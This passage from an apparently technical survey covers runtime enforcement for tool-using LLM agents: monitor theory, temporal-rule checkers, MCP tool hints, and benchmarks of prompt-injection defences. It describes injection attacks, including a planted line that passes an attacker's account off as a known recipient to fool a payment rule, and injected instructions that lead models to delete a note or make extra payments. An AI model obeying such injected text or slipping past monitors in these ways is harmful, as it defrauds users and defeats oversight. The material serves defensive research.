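- σ′ obeys the policy;
- if σ obeys the policy, then σ ≅ σ′.

Ligatti and colleagues give three common reasons for treating two sequences as equivalent: one has unnecessary actions, one replaces an action with another that does the same thing, or the two put independent actions in a different order. Agents depart from plans in the same ways.

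The looser definition makes the extra powers useful. In one example, a policy requires users to authenticate when they log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the resulting run is equivalent to the original, and if none follows, the original run violated the policy anyway. A truncation automaton can't enforce this policy, because stopping at the unauthenticated login could cut off an acceptable run.

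Inserting actions helps in other cases. Passengers on a San Francisco cable car may show their ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. So if a passenger is about to board without having shown a ticket, the monitor can insert a ticket check first. Dropping actions wouldn't help, since a passenger who never boards has not made an equivalent journey.

The policy must also treat equivalent sequences alike. Otherwise, a monitor allowed to output any equivalent run could turn an acceptable run into a forbidden one. Under the ledger-first policy, trace equivalence meets this condition only if the designer marks the ledger update and the receipt as dependent.

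Precise enforcement is usually the more realistic standard for agents. Ligatti and colleagues note that it often suits interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue. An agent is such a program, since it can't write the ledger entry until the payment returns a number.

### When the equivalence is too coarse

A bad choice of equivalence can make effective enforcement almost meaningless. Suppose a designer treats all runs that obey the policy as equivalent. This satisfies the condition that equivalent runs either all obey the policy or all violate it. Ligatti and colleagues also assume that an empty run obeys every policy. A monitor that blocks everything is then sound, because its empty output obeys the policy, and transparent, because that output counts as equivalent to any run that obeys the policy.

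Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, prove a similar result for a relation that lets a monitor delete any actions. The monitor can then enforce every policy that accepts the empty run by outputting nothing. They also consider a relation that lets the monitor add any actions as long as it keeps the original ones, and find that only a few unusual policies seem to be unenforceable. With this relation, an enforcement layer could add its own payment to the invoice run and still count as transparent.

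Even with a sensible equivalence, transparency applies only to acceptable runs. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) compares two monitors for a market where customers have to pay for the apples they take. One is Ligatti's own example, and the other is the monitor that Ligatti's general proof would construct. Suppose a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes them. The example monitor issues a warning and lets the purchase through, while the constructed one outputs nothing. The definition of effective enforcement gives no reason to prefer either monitor.

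Khoury and Hallé suggest a stronger requirement, under which a suppression monitor removes only the actions that violate the policy and keeps the rest. For example, it would block one bad email without cancelling all the invoice work around it. The plan check mostly does this, although blocking a step also holds up any steps that depend on it.

### Actions the monitor can't control

Khoury and Hallé also drop the assumption that a monitor can add or prevent any action. They distinguish four kinds:

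| Kind of action | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A vendor's reply |

A monitor can block an email, but Khoury and Hallé quote Ligatti and colleagues' point that it can't pretend to send the email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide not to send it. It also can't pretend to pay the invoice, because only a real payment produces a payment number.

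This limits how an enforcement layer can ensure that every payment gets a ledger entry. It can't hold the payment back until the agent submits the entry, because the entry needs the payment number. The layer could instead let the payment through and write the entry itself if the agent stops without writing it. But then the layer needs write access to the ledger, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. A layer that can only block calls can enforce only safety properties, and one that can only observe can enforce only a policy that no run could break.

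Tool results are harder to control than tool calls because they come from outside the agent. In *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) study monitors that handle both a system's inputs and its outputs. A monitor can refuse an input, or supply a default value if the system would otherwise wait forever, but it can't control what the environment sends. Similarly, an enforcement layer can withhold a web page from an agent, but it can't stop an attacker from planting instructions in the page.

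### Asking what could have happened

A run can obey the policy by luck. Suppose one agent pays the vendor, then a second updates the ledger and a third sends the receipt. The accounts department wants the ledger updated before the receipt is sent, and this time it was, but nothing guarantees that order the next time. Predictive monitoring looks for problems like this by checking whether any run in a set of forbidden runs is trace equivalent to the observed one.

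*Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2023) describes a Java program with two threads. One adds an entry to a list and sets a counter, and the other clears the list and resets the counter. The list and counter are consistent if one thread finishes before the other starts, but may not match if the threads overlap. An ordinary monitor might need many runs to detect this problem, whereas a predictive monitor can detect it from a single harmless run.

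The running time depends on how complicated the policy is. If a finite-state machine can recognise the forbidden runs, a known algorithm takes time proportional to *n*^α, where *n* is the number of actions and α is typically the number of threads. For three agents that make a thousand calls between them, that is about a billion steps. Ang and Mathur prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can be substantially faster in general.

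Pattern languages are much cheaper. A pattern language contains every run of the form

Σ\* *a*₁ Σ\* *a*₂ Σ\* … *a*ₖ Σ\*

where Σ\* stands for any sequence of actions, including none. In other words, the listed actions occur in that order, with anything in between. For these languages and unions of them, Ang and Mathur's algorithm reads the run once, takes time proportional to its length and uses a fixed amount of memory. "The receipt, then the ledger update" is a pattern with two actions. The restriction is reasonable for finding bugs, since many depend on the order of only a few events.

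Patterns can't express the absence of a call, as in "a payment with no earlier approval". But equivalent runs contain the same calls, so if the observed run contains one approval, the monitor can look for the pattern "payment, then approval" instead.

A prediction can justify adding a missing dependency to the plan, but it is a poor reason to block the current run, in which no error has occurred. Predictions are also only as reliable as the independence relation, because wrongly listing a pair of actions as independent leads to warnings about orders that can't occur.

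### Using rules instead of a plan

An enforcement layer can also do without an approved plan and accept any run that satisfies a set of temporal rules. For invoices, the rules might be:

- Never send a receipt before the payment.
- Pay only an account number that came from the vendor record.
- Pay each invoice at most once.
- After every payment, eventually update the ledger.

The layer can enforce the rules about receipts, accounts and repeated payments by blocking the call that would break them. It can't enforce the ledger rule this way, because the agent can always comply later.

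Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, handle this by giving each rule one of four verdicts during a run: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far or violated so far. After the payment but before the ledger update, the ledger rule is "violated so far". Their system reports a failure only if the run ends without the update.

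Each rule comes with assumptions about the agent's surroundings, for example that a policy service provides valid authorisations, so the system can distinguish the agent's failures from the service's. Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during the run and checking afterwards give the same verdict if the assumptions hold and the rule is a safety property. The software turns each rule into a finite-state machine, so the check doesn't use a language model.

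*AgentLTL* (July 2026) expresses rules for agents in a version of first-order temporal logic for finite runs. The rules can cover which tools an agent calls, in what order, how often, and with what arguments and results. They can also apply to every item in a list, as in "the agent eventually closes every file it opens". Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weight of the rules it satisfies divided by the total weight of all rules.

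The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without enforcement, they just scored each run after it finished. Under "block and warn", the software blocked a violating call and explained why, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft block", the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

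| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised the score for five of the seven models and the overall average from 0.76 to 0.85. Soft blocking, which ends the run, lowered the average slightly to 0.75 because the agent could no longer correct its mistakes. In real work, ending a run early could also leave a payment without its ledger entry.

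A harmless run can still get a low score. The researchers generated the rules from one correct run of each task, and one rule required calls to follow the full order of that run. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed this rule only 15.3% of the time but gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs. The paper attributes many of the order violations to models that skipped steps or ran calls in parallel. The tools only did arithmetic and stored nothing, so any two calls that didn't use each other's results could run in either order without changing the outcome. At least some of the violations were therefore probably harmless, and blocking them would reject harmless differences in order, as exact matching does.

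The researchers also used the score as a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Training on the rules can therefore reduce how often an enforcement layer has to step in, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes Agent-C, a system with rules such as "before", "after" and "in sequence". Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to test whether the result satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate another call. Agent-C can back up to an earlier point in the text of the call with open-weight models, but has to request a whole new call with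 closed models.

Rules can also query the current state. One shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The trace may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's records. A rule that used only the trace could miss a fraudulent refund.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline:

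| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance without any guardrail, 82.3% with AgentSpec (a system of hand-written rules), and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's perfect score is expected, because it refuses any call that breaks the rules it has been given, but the score doesn't show that those rules cover every harmful call. The utility figures are more informative, because blocking calls could easily have stopped agents from finishing their tasks. But utility counts only tasks completed within the policy, so some of the gain in utility may come from runs that previously finished by breaking it.

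### Rules need a history to check

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) provides the most useful evidence about what rules miss. It replays recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, and runs no agents itself. Rules in this logic can compare data from different calls and set time limits, such as "consent within the past 24 hours". The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky call: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device.

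They applied the rules to three sets of recordings. AgentDojo contains prompt injection attacks on agents that handle email, banking and similar work. Each attack in STAC is a chain of calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records from many fields.

| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% of 123 |
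| Attacks in STAC | 71.8% of 483 |
| Unsafe records in R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 16.3% of 270 |

The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an older model. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged a call before the final harmful one. In another 17.7%, the first flag came at the harmful call, which an enforcement layer could still block if it checks calls before they run. But the rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

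None of the AgentDojo recordings contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, which is no better than a list of risky tools would have done. The logic was not the problem, since two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks as MonPoly.

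Rules worked better when the trace contained relevant information to check. The researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. This reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

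However, an attacker may be able to write the history that a rule relies on. The researchers planted one line of text that presented the attacker's account as a known recipient. This defeated the payment rule in 94.0% of the runs it had previously flagged, and a similar line defeated the email rule in 99.0%. They then changed the rules to trust a recipient only if the name or account appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines stopped working, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The revised rules would still fail if an attacker controlled the tool that answered the lookup.

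Missing approvals are partly a result of benchmark design. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve later proposals. In τ-bench, users take part throughout, and the policy requires agents to confirm changes with them. The researchers found an approval before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC attacks. τ-bench has no attacks, though, so it can't measure how many an approval rule would catch.

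The study proposes that every recorded event include 12 fields, including the time, the source of the data, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. None of the three attack collections records real times or structured changes of state, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. In one test, MonPoly correctly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express such rules, but not how well they would work in practice.

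### What plans and rules let through

A plan and a set of rules treat unexpected calls differently. The table compares the plan check with the four invoice rules:

| Run | Plan check | Invoice rules |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped lookups | Allowed | Allowed |
| Added balance check | Blocked unless the layer makes an exception for lookups | Allowed |
| Chat instead of email | Blocked | Allowed |
| Early receipt | Blocked | Blocked |
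| Unrequested payment of another vendor's invoice | Blocked | Allowed |
| Agent stops after the payment | Reported at the end | Reported at the end |

The plan check blocks any call that isn't in the plan, so its typical error is a false block. A false pass is the typical error of the rules, which allow any call they don't forbid. For example, an injected instruction to pay a genuine vendor's invoice early could satisfy all four rules, even though the user never asked for the payment.

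The two approaches also require different work from people. A user or planner must produce a new plan for each task, and someone must work out which tools depend on each other. Experts can write rules once and reuse them for many tasks, but they have to anticipate what might go wrong. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could translate written policies into Agent-C's language. This saves effort, but it doesn't add rules that the policy left out.

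A designer can combine the two, because a partially ordered plan is equivalent to a set of rules. Each arrow in the plan becomes a "before" rule, each step gets a rule against repeating it, and a final rule forbids all other calls. Limiting that final rule to consequential calls would let the balance check through and still block the unrequested payment. The designer could then add rules that apply to every plan, such as taking account numbers only from the vendor record. The layer would still block the chat message but could refer it to the user instead of refusing it outright.

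## What deployed tools declare about their effects

Every rule for equivalence depends on facts about tools, such as which ones only read data and which ones read or change the same records. An enforcement layer that works with other people's tools usually has to rely on what those tools declare. Many agents reach their tools through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called the server offers the tools and sends a list of them to the host, the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. The server can attach four hints about each tool's effects.

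### The four hints

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines the hints and the value a host should assume when one is missing:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool only reads and changes no state | False |
| Destructive | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
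| Open-world | The tool can deal with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The cautious defaults mean that a host should assume a tool without hints can change or destroy data, have further effects each time a call is repeated, and interact with external entities. The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that aren't read-only.

The definition of read-only is stricter than everyday usage because it excludes creating, updating or deleting data in any system. Taken literally, it rules out lookups that mark an email as read or add to an access log, though many developers would probably still label those read-only.

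The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company might trust only servers it runs, but most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

### What hints can and can't do

That last observation comes from a March 2026 blog post in which the Model Context Protocol maintainers reviewed the hints. When they first discussed the idea, one of the protocol's creators asked how a host could use a flag that it couldn't trust, and another participant wanted hosts to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

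A host can use hints to skip a confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive call, retry an idempotent call after a failure, or treat an open-world tool's output with suspicion. But hints can't make a model resist injected instructions, and a server can still label a tool read-only and delete files with it. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

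A tool's risk also depends on what else is in the session. An attacker can steal data if an agent can read private data, read untrusted content and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. These abilities often come from different servers, so the danger isn't apparent from any single tool's hints. In the invoice example, an added balance check is fairly safe if the agent's only other tools pay and email approved vendors. It is riskier if the agent can also open web pages, because opening one could leak the balance.

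The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. A declaration that is useful only if true should be a contract, which the authorization layer or the runtime must enforce. By this test, an equivalence rule needs contracts, since a single false entry in the independence relation let through six bad orders of the invoice plan.

Few hosts act on the hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default approval settings of 41 open-source hosts and agent toolkits. Thirty-two have no approval step. Only Codex CLI bases its approval decisions on the hints, although VS Code also skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only.

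The researchers also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user about any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. Across all pairs of a host and a destructive tool in their sample, the share in which the tool runs without enforced approval would fall from 74.9% to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that their software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. An enforcement layer that follows the cautious defaults would likewise produce fewer false passes but many more false blocks or questions.

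### How many tools have hints

Trofimov and Novikov counted hints across the official MCP registry as of July 27, 2026. The registry listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had an internet address. They requested a tool list from each of these but didn't call any tools. About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total.

| Hints on the tool | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
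| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| None | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint, true or false, on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, which explains most of the first row. Servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of all tools, but usually on tools they also marked read-only, where the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructive hint that could affect a decision.

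A tool that deletes files but has no hints falls in the second row, so the 3.1% isn't an estimate of how many tools are destructive. A host that follows the defaults will still treat such a tool as destructive.

In August 2026, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that users install on their own computers from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each server once, without making repairs or supplying passwords. Only 195 worked, and they offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Every server that offered tools put hints on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122).

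The largest publisher accounts for most of the difference between 26.0% and 58.8%, since excluding it raises the census figure from 26.0% to 47.2%. The two surveys also covered different servers, with one looking at internet services and the other at locally installed packages. Chance may explain some of the remaining gap. One server in Afsar's sample offers 300 tools, so whether its developer labels all or none of them changes the result by about 11 percentage points.

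The share of tools without hints differs in other samples. Afsar found no hints on 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, while *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools, so 82% had none. A designer would learn more from counting the hints on the tools their own agent uses.

These surveys measure coverage, meaning how often developers fill in the fields. They don't show whether the hints are accurate, because nobody compared them with what the tools did. A server that marked every tool read-only, including one that makes payments, would raise the coverage figures.

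### Whether the hints are true

No published study appears to have run a broad sample of MCP tools and compared their effects with their hints. The closest evidence comes from researchers who read the tools' source code.

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used two language models to classify 366 tools, with a third to settle disagreements. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step on the server nor a destructive hint, and that another 20% have only the hint. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 43–88% and 6–44%. By default, hosts should assume that a tool without the hint is destructive, so omitting it is not a false declaration.

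The 5.4% of pairs that would still run without approval are more worrying, because they involve destructive tools whose hints mark them as read-only or non-destructive. Including destructive tools that the researchers' software missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. But some of these hints may be accurate. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, whereas MCP's definition contrasts destructive changes with additions. A developer could reasonably argue that an email tool only adds a message. Because careful people can disagree in this way about what the hint means, these figures don't measure how many hints are false.

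Some tools require a confirmation argument, such as confirm=true, that the model can fill in without asking anyone. In tests with five low-cost models, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a note. The planted text didn't mention the argument, but the tool's description did. The models supplied the argument and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. An enforcement layer therefore shouldn't treat confirm=true in a trace as evidence that the user approved the call.

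Written descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare tools' names, inputs and descriptions with their code. Of 17,030 tools, 1,907 (11.2%) had a mismatch. In about a quarter of those, or 2.8% of all the tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. For example, a tool described as only fetching the weather might also save the city to the user's history and report the query to an analytics service.

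People checked 400 of the results and found that the software had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 tools and missed a mismatch in 5 of another 200. The software passed most tools, so scaling up these error rates suggests that the true share of mismatched tools is nearer 13%. Since 8.3% of servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, a designer who finds one misdescribed tool on a server has good reason to check the rest.

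A language model can fill in missing labels fairly well from tool descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model's label for a tool's main action matched the consensus of three people for 95.8% of the 120 tools tested. But the people saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, so a misleading description could have fooled both them and the model.

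With a small set of tools, a designer can write the labels by hand. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does this for the 69 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark. It labels 44 as lookups of the user's own data and 24 as writing or acting on the outside world. The remaining tool fetches web pages and has its own category because it can leak data. With hand labeling, the server's developer no longer decides the labels, but these labels still came from descriptions and apply only to those 69 tools.

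### What accurate hints would leave out

If every hint were accurate, an enforcement layer could infer that two read-only calls commute, so it would accept the swapped lookups in the invoice example. It couldn't infer that the ledger update and the receipt commute, because both change something and the hints don't specify what. It would therefore accept two orders of the plan instead of four.

Whether two calls commute depends on the pair, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't solve this. With a tool that sets an invoice's status, marking invoice A "paid" and invoice B "disputed" gives the same result in either order, but if both calls apply to invoice A, the later one determines its status. Both pairs use the same tool with the same hints, so no rule based on the hints alone can tell them apart.

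Similarly, the idempotent hint only covers repeating a call when nothing else has changed in between. If an agent marks an invoice "paid", a colleague then marks it "disputed", and the agent repeats its call, the second call erases the colleague's change.

Hints also can't establish that one tool can replace another. An email tool, a chat tool and a tool that posts messages on a public website could all have identical hints. MCP has no field for a message's recipient or for which tools are acceptable substitutes. The recipient is one of the call's arguments, and the enforcement layer has to identify which one.

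Model Context Protocol also doesn't mark which resource a call touches. A shopping server might create a basket, return an identifier for it and expect that identifier in later calls, but the protocol treats the identifier as ordinary text. Such identifiers matter more since the July revision, which removed the sessions in which a server could remember the basket (*Key Changes*, 2026). This change helps a little, because the identifier now appears in the trace. An enforcement layer configured with the argument that holds the identifier can detect that two calls use different baskets, but it still can't rule out that both calls draw on the same stock.

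The July list includes no changes to the four hints. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, a group formed in April is reviewing draft proposals on topics such as sensitive data and checks before a call. The group can only recommend changes.

Researchers have proposed richer descriptions:

- *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool a footprint of what it reads and writes. Software can use the footprints to prove that two calls don't interact, which is the read-and-write test for swapping calls.
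- *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) classes tools as read, write or commit. A commit is irreversible or reaches beyond the caller's own data, and always requires a preview. Each tool also declares which objects it covers and which inputs identify a repeated request.

Footprints would help most with reordering, since they could distinguish the update to invoice A from the update to invoice B. However, like the declarations Atomix relies on, they would have to be accurate.

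### What contracts could add

Trofimov and Novikov propose contracts that tools would declare in a standard form, so that each agent system needn't work them out separately. The contracts answer three questions:

| Question | What a tool could offer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the call take effect? | A way to check the outcome, or a request identifier that makes retries safe | The bank pays only once for each payment reference |
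| Can the software preview, delay or undo the effect? | A quote, a temporary hold, or a cancellation with stated conditions | A hotel holds a room for an hour |
| What if others use the same resource? | A list of operations that commute, a service that orders the rest, and rules on who sees an effect before it is final | A ledger declares that updates to different invoices commute |

The third kind belongs to the shared resource, not to a single tool. The software reading a contract should also record whether each property is established, assumed or unknown. Otherwise it might try to cancel a booking when cancellation is only assumed to work.

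MCP partly provides the first kind through a feature called tasks, which gives the host an identifier for checking on a long-running call. But if the reply containing the identifier gets lost, the host is no better off. Previews also have limits. In a negotiation, for example, an agent can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without making it.

Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what software can guarantee when it sees only its own requests and the tool's replies. They argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

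If the bank never answers a payment request and offers no way to check whether the payment went through, every way of finishing the task is risky. Retrying could pay the vendor twice, and continuing as if the payment succeeded could leave the vendor unpaid. Asking for a refund could return money that was never sent, while abandoning the task could leave a completed payment in place. An enforcement layer can wait, but then the task stays unfinished.

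When two irreversible calls don't commute, something has to order them before they take effect, because software has no general way to repair the result afterward.

Other people may respond to an agent's action before the agent reverses it. For example, a supplier might start work after receiving an offer that the agent then withdraws, and the withdrawal doesn't undo that work. An enforcement layer therefore can't treat "send, then withdraw" as equivalent to sending nothing, even if the agent's own records end up the same. The only safe control is to hold the offer until it is final.

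When a plan includes several irreversible calls to separate services, software can't ensure that either all of them take effect or none do unless the services cooperate. Each service would have to prepare its change, wait, and then complete it on request. Banks and email providers don't generally offer this to agents, so even if an agent follows the approved plan exactly, a crash can leave the vendor paid but without a receipt.

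## Experiments that loosen or tighten plan checking

Tool declarations contain too little information for software to work out which departures from a plan are harmless, so designers of enforcement layers tend to choose a rule and test it. The usual experiment runs an agent on simulated tasks, some with ordinary data and some with an instruction injected into the data it reads. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. False blocks tend to lower benign utility, while false passes tend to raise the attack success rate.

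### Three sets of tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the most widely used test set, with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. An agent can plan most of them in advance. For example, if the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, it can predict that it will read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent has to plan again after seeing data in only 6 of the 97 tasks. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo just by holding the agent to its first plan.

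The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 attacked cases. Its runs average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and its data contain malicious instructions as well as helpful ones, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the 60 tasks by what the user's request leaves open. The request leaves the action open in 12 tasks, leaves only an argument open in 30, and specifies everything in the other 18. So although AgentDyn was built to defeat fixed plans, its requests more often leave out a value than a step.

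*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLure, a set of 40 tasks, each subjected to eight kinds of attack. The requests leave out details that the agent must find, and the injected text imitates the evidence the agent is looking for. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill contains a note asking for a second payment of the same amount to another account as a "service charge".

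### Loosening a strict plan

*DRIFT* is the clearest experiment on how strict a plan check should be, because it tests a fixed plan and then relaxes it. The full system works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model turns the user's request into the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it.
2. The model also writes a checklist for each call, with the arguments it needs and where their values should come from.
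3. When the agent proposes a call, the system compares it with the sequence and the checklist. If both match, the call runs.
4. If the call departs from the sequence, the system looks at the class of the tool. A tool that only reads may run.
5. If the tool writes data or acts on a third party, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, the call runs and joins the plan. Otherwise the system asks the user, which the experiments counted as a refusal.
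6. After each call, another model looks for instructions in the result that conflict with the request, and software masks them before the agent stores the result. This part is the isolator.

In the invoice example, the swapped lookups and the balance check would run automatically, and a model would review the chat message. The early receipt is a planned call made out of order, so the model might well accept it as something the user wanted. The checklist has a better chance of catching it, because its payment number should come from a payment. Approving reads automatically is looser than applying the four conditions for a harmless lookup, since a query can send private data to an outsider.

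The researchers added the parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figures are now history as a measure of how well agents perform, but the comparison is still useful:

| Setup on AgentDojo | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan with departures allowed | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
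| Departures allowed, plus isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Isolator alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but also stopped the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Allowing departures from the plan reduced that loss by three-quarters and raised attack success by about 3 percentage points. That looks like a good trade-off, though it might not be acceptable to a bank.

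The experiment switched on automatic approval of reads and the model's judgement of writes together, so we can't tell how much of the recovered utility came from harmless lookups, or which of the two changes let the extra attacks through. The isolator also complicates the comparison because it edits what the agent reads and doesn't check the plan. By itself, it removed most of the successful attacks and lowered utility by only 2 points.

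On tasks with one or two calls, agents did about as well under a fixed plan as under a flexible one. On tasks with three or more, success fell sharply under the fixed plan but held steady under the flexible one. This would be expected if each extra call gives the planner another chance to guess wrong.

### Tasks that defeat a fixed plan

CaMeL extends the fixed-plan approach by having a model translate the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but its benign utility was 18.9 points below DRIFT's.

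On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that means little when it completed nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to CaMeL's reliance on an initial plan. Inadequate policies may be another reason. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests on the grounds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. With better policies, it might complete some tasks.

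DRIFT's flexibility helped less on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* measured DRIFT's benign utility on AgentDyn at 18% with GPT-4o-mini and 30% with the larger GPT-4o. Without a defence, the same models scored 50% and 53%.

In November 2026, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, retested both systems on newer tasks. Their software takes a benchmark that measures only how well agents work, finds places where an attacker could plausibly insert text, and generates attacks for them. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model:

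| Tasks | Measure | No defence | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (personal apps) | Benign utility | 82.5% | 70.5% | 33.7% |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | Attack success | 50.0% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| VitaBench (customer service) | Benign utility | 96.0% | 83.7% | Incompatible |
| VitaBench (customer service) | Attack success | 45.9% | 18.8% | Incompatible |

On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, CaMeL again completed no tasks. DRIFT's benign utility was 68.9%, compared with 82.2% for the undefended agent.

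These attacks adapted to the defence. DRIFT's designers had also tried adaptive attacks, on AgentDojo, and found success rates of only 2.05% and 1.97%. The tasks, models and attacks all differ, so the tenfold gap has no single explanation, but I would give the newer figures more weight than tests that designers run on their own systems. The newer figures could still overstate the harm, because an attack counted as successful once the agent requested the malicious call, whether or not the call worked. I would also be cautious about CaMeL's zeros, since the researchers note limits on how their attacks reached it.

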